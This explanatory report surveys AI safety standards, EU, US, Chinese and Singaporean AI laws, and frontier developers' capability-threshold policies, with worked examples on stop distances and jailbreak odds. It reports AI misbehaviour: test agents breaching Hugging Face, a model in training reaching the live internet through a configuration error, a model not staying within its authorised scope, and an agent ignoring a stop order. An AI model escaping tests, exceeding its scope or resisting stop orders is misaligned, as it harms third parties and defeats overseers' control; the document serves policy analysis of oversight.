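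The next thing to establish is how far the robot travels after a stop command. With speed v, a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

If the radio and software take 0.3 seconds and the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, then d = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres. But the supervisor also has to notice the danger and press the button. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the robot covers another 3 metres, for a total of 4.6 metres. She can't protect a packer who steps out 2 metres ahead of the robot. An automatic sensor with a delay of 0.1 seconds would stop the robot in 1.2 metres, so the operator needs one. The European draft covers this kind of case in its clauses on reaction time and on interventions that no person can make in time.

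The operator must then deal with a lost radio signal. The robot could brake by itself if it receives no signal for 0.5 seconds, which would stop it within 2 metres. But it would still be unable to receive radio commands, and TS 8200 counts a system that cannot receive instructions as out of control even when it is standing still. The red switch solves this by giving the supervisor a control point that doesn't depend on the radio.

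During the handover, the robot stops, its navigation software releases the motors, and the handset takes control of them and confirms that it has. The tests should include a handover that fails halfway, because it could dangerously leave both controllers, or neither, driving the motors. The supervisor must also know the robot's state, since a robot with a raised load of 400 kilograms needs different handling from an empty one.

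Repeated tests show how reliable the stop function is. If it failed once in every 100 attempts, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

After 300 successful tests, the operator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 successful tests. The results apply only to conditions like those tested, so the tests should include heavy loads, wet floors and the corners where the radio signal is weak.

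The same warehouse might use a software agent that orders stock and updates the records. The operator would have to show much the same things, but with different evidence.

| What to show | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor can see its state | A screen shows "travelling" or "lifting" | A log shows "planning", "awaiting approval" or "order sent" |
| A stop order takes effect | The brakes work even if the navigation software fails | A separate program holds the passwords and blocks further actions |
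| It stops in a safe state | It stands still with the load lowered | It leaves no task half done |
| A person can take over | She has the handset and knows the load | She has a list of open orders, promises to suppliers and scheduled tasks |
| The test covers bad conditions | Lost radio signal, wet floor | Network failure, an agent that ignores the order to stop |

The third row is harder to apply to software than it looks. Suppose an agent is updating the records to move 50 boxes from one warehouse to another. It subtracts 50 from the first, and the supervisor stops it before it adds 50 to the second. The records are now missing 50 boxes. Database engineers avoid this by making the two steps a transaction, which either completes fully or has no effect. TS 8200 defines the term. An e-mail to a supplier can't be part of such a transaction, because nobody can unsend it. For actions like that,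 the operator would do better to require approval beforehand than to rely on the European draft's function for reversing an output.

### Do the standards fit general-purpose models?

The robot fits TS 8200 well because it has only a few states and one job. A general-purpose model, by contrast, may translate a poem, write a contract and search a network for weaknesses within an hour, and its visible state each time is "generating text". Its internal state consists of billions of numbers that no supervisor can read as "safe" or "unsafe". If the operator followed TS 8200 literally and treated every uncertain state as unsafe, the model would count as unsafe nearly all the time, and the label would not help the supervisor decide when to intervene.

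The other documents also assume a defined purpose. Standard 22989 defines an AI system by its outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". In TS 8200, control means comparing output with expected output, so someone must have an expectation to compare against. NIST's provision on deactivating a system applies when results don't fit the intended use, but a developer who sells a model for "any professional task" has excluded very few uses.

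ISO and IEC concede much of this in a report on safety-critical equipment, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). They acknowledge that engineers find it difficult to explain why machine-learning functions behave as they do or to guarantee their performance. They also list problems for testing, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictability. If a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour also moves away from what the engineers tested, so the stop function might pass all 3,000 tests in March and be attached to a rather different system by June.

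No standards body is known to have answered the criticism directly, but the documents suggest a reply. TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes it controllable. The second doesn't need a model of how the first works. On this view, controllability is most useful when engineers can't explain or verify what the AI does, and a few coarse states, such as "connected" and "disconnected", may be enough. The report on safety-critical equipment similarly describes a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. NIST published a generative AI companion to its framework in 2024, listing risks and suggested actions.

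In Europe, JTC 21's standards support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have a particular use, while separate rules and a code of practice cover general-purpose models. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model can define the tool's purpose, states and limits even though the model's developer could not.

The reply is convincing about how to stop a system, but much less so about when. A separate program that holds an agent's passwords, like the control layer that Li and colleagues proposed, can cut the agent off no matter what it is doing. But someone still has to recognise when plausible text or ordinary-looking commands have become dangerous. A better way to stop the system would not have made OpenAI act on its warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

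## What do laws and government agreements require?

Most AI laws and government agreements in place in late 2026 require developers to assess risks, publish plans for dealing with them and report serious failures. Few forbid a system from having a particular ability. The exceptions are narrow, but some give regulators powers over the most capable models that go beyond reporting requirements.

### The European Union: human oversight of high-risk systems

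The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 14, on human oversight, applies to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams, and the safety parts of products such as medical devices and lifts. The same language model is part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but not when it summarises meeting minutes.

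The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system, such as a stop button, and identifies others for the customer to put in place. The customer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many bad outputs overseers must catch, so a company could comply and still have an overseer who misses most of them.

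The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they judge the rule disproportionate. The rule restricts what people may do with a match but leaves the system's ability to identify faces unchanged.

None of this is binding yet. After the postponement, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems put on the market before those dates will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. National authorities will enforce the duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

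### The European Union: the most capable models

Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Article 51 puts a model in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can rely on tests and benchmarks, or designate a model itself, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A model is also presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, and may argue that its model is an exception.

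Article 51 comes closer than most legal triggers to a test of capability, but it judges a model relative to the most advanced ones. A model that is among the best in the world in 2026 and can give real help to someone designing a pathogen may be well behind the best by 2028 and still just as dangerous. The fixed computing threshold is a cruder test, but it would probably keep such a model in the class.

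Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from intruders. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A developer can meet these duties however capable its model is, as long as it deals adequately with the risks.

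The safety chapter of the Code of Practice explains how to do this. Developers who sign it must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They promise to continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. This limits development, but each company writes its own criteria. Signing is voluntary, although a developer who doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

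The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds the developer's measures inadequate, it can require better ones under Article 93, or require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal is the Act's strongest power over general-purpose AI, and it could keep a model off the European market because of its capabilities. This would limit access to the model, but the developer could still use it elsewhere.

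### California

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it will do if so. A company that exceeds its own published limit breaks the law. But the company chooses the limit, and it may raise it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

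SB 53 also covers models that never go on sale. Large developers must submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public records requests. The Attorney General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, all frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat to life. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company, the law would not necessarily require anyone to report it.

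Lawmakers replaced harder requirements with softer ones as the law developed. An earlier version included annual outside audits, but the final law does not. That version also covered the ability to shut a model down, but the California Assembly noted that this was "a disclosure requirement only". The state's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have that ability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

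In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that prepare for outside checks of AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the systems' safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law limits what a model can do. They also don't seem to require every frontier developer to undergo an assessment, since Newsom's advisers recommended that requirement two months later.

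An executive order the same month told officials to speed up both laws and study further ones. The studies covered an emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order itself did not require a shutoff.

The resulting report came out in November. It recommends that the state set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, including auditor licences that the state could revoke and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, down from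 15 days.

Under the proposed shutdown power, officials could order a company to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The company could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate.

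The report also proposes letting the state cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. This would be a rare limit on development that a government could set as a number. But the report recommends holding the power in reserve. In *Newsom*, the campaign AI Special Session quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately", but asks lawmakers to impose one anyway.

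None of these recommendations is law. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new legislation. State senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney has proposed one on standards and mandatory evaluations. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, supports standards, independent verification, incident reports and "real shutdown authority". Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Becerra did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report.

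Any new law may also take time to apply. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January. A legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) thought a special session before 4 January was unlikely. Wiblin says a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 by default. Lawmakers could make it apply immediately if two-thirds of both houses voted for it, or about three months after a special session if it passed there by a simple majority. Faster action would therefore require either a two-thirds vote or an early decision by Becerra to call a special session.

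### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers of frontier models and requires them to publish and follow safety frameworks. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the rules, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

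The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text closer to California's, leaving a law about what a company must publish.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits of large developers, a requirement that California removed from SB 53. An auditor can check whether a company runs the tests its framework describes, which readers can't tell from the published framework. But an audit, like certification of an AI management system, holds a company only to the limits it sets itself.

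### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2026, the White House proposed a framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The framework was not law when AGORA recorded it in July.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

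The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

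Nearly all of the Accord is procedural. The exception is in the first layer, where the companies make a promise about behaviour. They will keep their models from hacking, or from entering technical systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The promise is a demanding one after that summer's breaches. But the Accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company's auditor could judge the promise differently.

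Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They will also announce their plans for putting the internal controls in place by that day. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The dates make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has taken these steps, but don't help them judge the quality of the work.

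Evidence from earlier voluntary commitments is mixed. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test the security of their systems and share information. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). MIT Technology Review had earlier found more progress on testing and cybersecurity than on public reports of what models can do. FedScoop also noted that the companies might have done some of this work without the promises.

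The Accord could have more influence later, because its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The wording of those laws would matter, because an executive order signed the same day tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and asks for a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard. In most other writing, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people. A later statute that restricted "super intelligence" without defining it carefully could also cover ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

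### China and Singapore

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The second version, from September 2025, grades risks by how a system is used, how widely it is used and how capable it is. It also recommends ways for people to intervene and stop a system that gets out of control.

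The first version, from September 2024, called on developers to screen their training data and exclude sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. American and European law has no such provision. A government was thus recommending a limit on the model a year before *Deep Ignorance* reported results from testing one of this kind. But the recommendation was only guidance, and it included no way to check that the material was absent.

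Under binding Chinese measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the service to the public. The authorities can therefore delay or block its release. They mainly review content, including political content, so a model with strong hacking abilities could still pass.

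Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and planned to revise it in response to feedback. The framework is voluntary and aimed at organisations that use agents as well as those that build models. Under the framework, these organisations should limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deploying it, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and give its users enough information to use it responsibly. No official would check whether an organisation had followed this advice, but a customer could make the framework part of a contract.

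### Does any law forbid a capability?

Most of the evidence suggests that current law regulates procedure and disclosure more than capability. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described the state's requirements as "focused largely on the public reporting" of capabilities, uses, risks and incidents. That description also fits New York's law fairly well.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One ban covers social scoring that leads to people being treated badly without justification or in unrelated contexts. Another covers software that infers people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply to uses, so a company may sell emotion-recognition software for market research but not for monitoring pupils' emotions at school.

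The EU's ban on building facial recognition databases comes closer to banning a capability. It forbids selling or using AI systems that create or expand such databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. But it does not require general-purpose agents to be incapable of writing and running a program that does this.

Governments have more control over whether a model is on the market than over what it can do. The European Commission can withdraw a model, China can keep a service from opening, and the United States has used export controls to shut down models, including Anthropic's. Governments can use these powers to respond to a capability even where no statute names one, and how they use them depends heavily on officials' discretion.

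Laws that are not specific to AI can also apply to AI companies. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. If Bonta wins, the court could impose restrictions on testing that the legislature has not enacted.

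Lawmakers have considered stricter rules. Under an early draft of California's SB 1047, a developer could determine, before training a large model, that it could reasonably rule out the model having a "hazardous capability" or coming close to having one. The determination had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications to the model. A developer who could not make it had to meet further requirements, including being able to shut the model down fully. Even this draft attached duties to the capability rather than banning it. A later version required a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol before training began.

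One reason for the retreat may be that the determination was hard to make. A developer would have had to predict what a model could do before building it, and then show that it lacked an ability, which is harder than showing that it has one.

### Should the law regulate procedure or capability?

The case for procedural rules starts from how little governments know about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom convened after his veto, recommended transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting partly because they produce evidence for later rules. The report drew on the history of tobacco, whose makers knew far more about the danger than the public did. A disclosure law reduces that gap without requiring lawmakers to guess which AI abilities will be dangerous.

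Procedural rules also allow useful work that a ban would prevent. A ban on models that can find flaws in software, for example, would take a valuable tool from the people who repair those flaws. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047 to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a system regardless of context. The institute accuses him of doing much the same in a later executive order. His objection is still a good one against broad bans, but it is weaker against a narrow rule about weapons or about AI systems that do their own research.

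A requirement to publish can have more effect than it seems to, because once a company says publicly that it tests for a danger, employees can report it if it doesn't, and a prosecutor can use the statement against it. SB 53 makes this easier by protecting whistle-blowers and forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on the difference between what the company said about safety and what he alleges it did.

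Critics of procedural rules can point out that a company may follow every procedure and still build something it cannot control. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it only required the company to have a framework and set no standard for isolating tests. Reports also come after the event, so they can do little about sudden, irreversible harm.

Outside auditors could help, but the companies usually choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues, CalMatters reports. The November recommendations suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies. This would remove the most direct source of the pressure, though Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth.

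Penalties vary greatly too. Take a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion. Ignoring exchange rates, the most the EU could fine it for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue. A company might reasonably treat the second figure as a cost of doing business. Bad publicity and private lawsuits could still hurt it more than the penalty.

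Stricter rules are probably harder to defend in court than disclosure laws, though companies can also challenge disclosure laws as compelled speech. Wiblin expects companies to challenge California's plan on grounds of free speech, due process and the limits on a state's power to regulate conduct outside its borders. If companies challenged a shutdown order, courts would have to uphold it quickly for it to be useful.

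I think the procedural approach is reasonable where nobody can yet describe a safe limit, but too weak where someone can. Lawmakers don't know how good at biology a model can safely be, but they do know that agents in a hacking test shouldn't be able to reach the internet by accident. They could require a developer to prove to an outsider, before the test starts, that the agents can't. Neither SB 53 nor the Accord specifies such a rule, but California's proposed minimum standards could include one.

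### How the instruments compare

In the table, "process" has the same meaning as in the comparison of standards.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it limits | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A banned practice | Uses, and occasionally systems made for them | National authorities | Since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk use | Process; also action on unconfirmed biometric matches | National authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
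| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | High-impact capabilities | Process; the Commission can also restrict access to the market | European Commission | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | A developer's signature | Process, and development beyond risks the developer accepts | European Commission, through the Act | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training computation; revenue for the heavier duties | Process, including compliance with the developer's own limits | Attorney General | Since January 2026 |
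| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Work as a verifier or auditor of AI | Process of the verifiers and auditors | State agencies | Signed September 2026; officials are preparing them |
| California's September 2026 order | None; it instructs officials | Nothing yet; it led to proposals on shutdown and development | Governor | Report published November 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Process | Attorney General, with a new state office | January 2027 |
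| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Process, with an annual audit | Enforcement details unconfirmed | Start date unconfirmed |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | Process, and a promise about behaviour | Nobody; companies hire auditors | First deadlines December 2026 and January 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | None; it gives guidance | Process, with advice on limiting models through their data | Nobody | Second version September 2025 |
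| Singapore's framework for agents | An organisation's decision to use agents | Access and process, by recommendation | Nobody | Since January 2026 |

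## How do developers tie safeguards to capability levels?

Laws such as California's SB 53 hold developers to limits they write for themselves. The largest developers have mostly written theirs as if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further training until they are.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, written by someone who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not even keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to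 pause training at the first warning signs, because it would already be storing the model when the ability emerged.

In symbols, the commitment is

C ≥ X ⇒ S ≥ Y,

where C is the model's capability and S is the strength of the safeguards around it. A developer can honour this by strengthening the safeguards or by keeping the model below X. It can also honour it on paper by raising X or lowering Y, so it matters who can revise the policy.

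People who disagree about how near the danger is can agree on such a commitment, since it requires little of developers until a model has the capability. It limits development conditionally, because the developer may go on making the model more capable once the safeguards are ready, at least until the next threshold.

### The company frameworks

By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks that tie safeguards to capability levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features such policies share, including conditions for halting development, tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, and oversight from inside and outside the company.

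The latest known version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of capability and sets two levels in each. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

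| Area | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
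| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security | Automates AI research fully |

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Of OpenAI's Critical thresholds, only the one for self-improvement includes a number. A model reaches it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The lag is serious, because at four weeks per generation, three months of confirmation would allow about three more generations. OpenAI's other test for self-improvement, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", should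 give an earlier warning, but it has no number.

OpenAI decides internally which safeguards to apply. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI safety levels, loosely modelled on US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level is a set of protections, whereas High and Critical describe what a model can do. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic adopted its level 3 measures with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after finding that the model increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. The measures included protection against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any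 request.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and puts an alert threshold below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. This kind of alert addresses the timing problem in the Carnegie example because the developer starts preparing before the commitment takes effect.

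OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all set thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have formal thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy does not. Each company uses its own categories and judges its own models, so a customer who knows that one company rates its model High cannot tell which level another company would give it.

### From High to Critical

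OpenAI's ratings of its models' cyber capabilities rose from High to Critical in seven months. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as High. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 models, later gave them the same rating.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, encryption of the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

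After its models breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI barred frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then allowed tasks to resume case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

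OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

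Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework calls for a halt at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run four days before it formally declared the threshold crossed. *Path to Astra* describes measures against the two dangers that the safeguards have to cover: misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. Whether OpenAI has published a fuller Critical standard is unconfirmed.

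The measures against misuse start with refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and uses classifiers to block dangerous requests. The calculation still explains why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone for a Critical model.

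OpenAI also limited access to GPT-6 Astra. It released the model on 3 September to organisations in its Daybreak programme for trusted users, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, even demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for such work. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

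Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI delayed development, restricted who could use the model's cyber abilities and trained the model to refuse everyone else. It left those abilities in the model, so securing them still depends on protecting the weights.

### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it in September. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

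A capability level could hardly have stopped this release, because OpenAI had just released a model at the Critical level. The problem was the model's propensity to exceed its instructions. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in highly capable models and lists "undermining safeguards" as a subject for further research, but it sets no level for how often a model may exceed its instructions.

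OpenAI has since moved towards behavioural tests that can stop a model from advancing. It now requires an alignment evaluation before employees may use a model like Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). By November, a model also needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release.

Another training pause that September was not tied to a threshold either. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports. OpenAI has since built a central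 control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, even if the research team has no way to shut the model down itself.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. This rule is simpler than an if-then commitment because it applies to every frontier training run, so nobody has to decide first whether the model has reached a particular capability level.

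### What OpenAI released next

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card addendum for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company apparently did not hold back the whole 6.1 series. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as severe. It also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Only selected customers who do authorised security work could use it.

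GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High in self-improvement.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Cyber rating | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
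| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | High, as a precaution | Release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | Release, with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Unconfirmed | No release |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Critical | Release to vetted customers only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical | Release, with reduced cyber refusals for a smaller vetted group |

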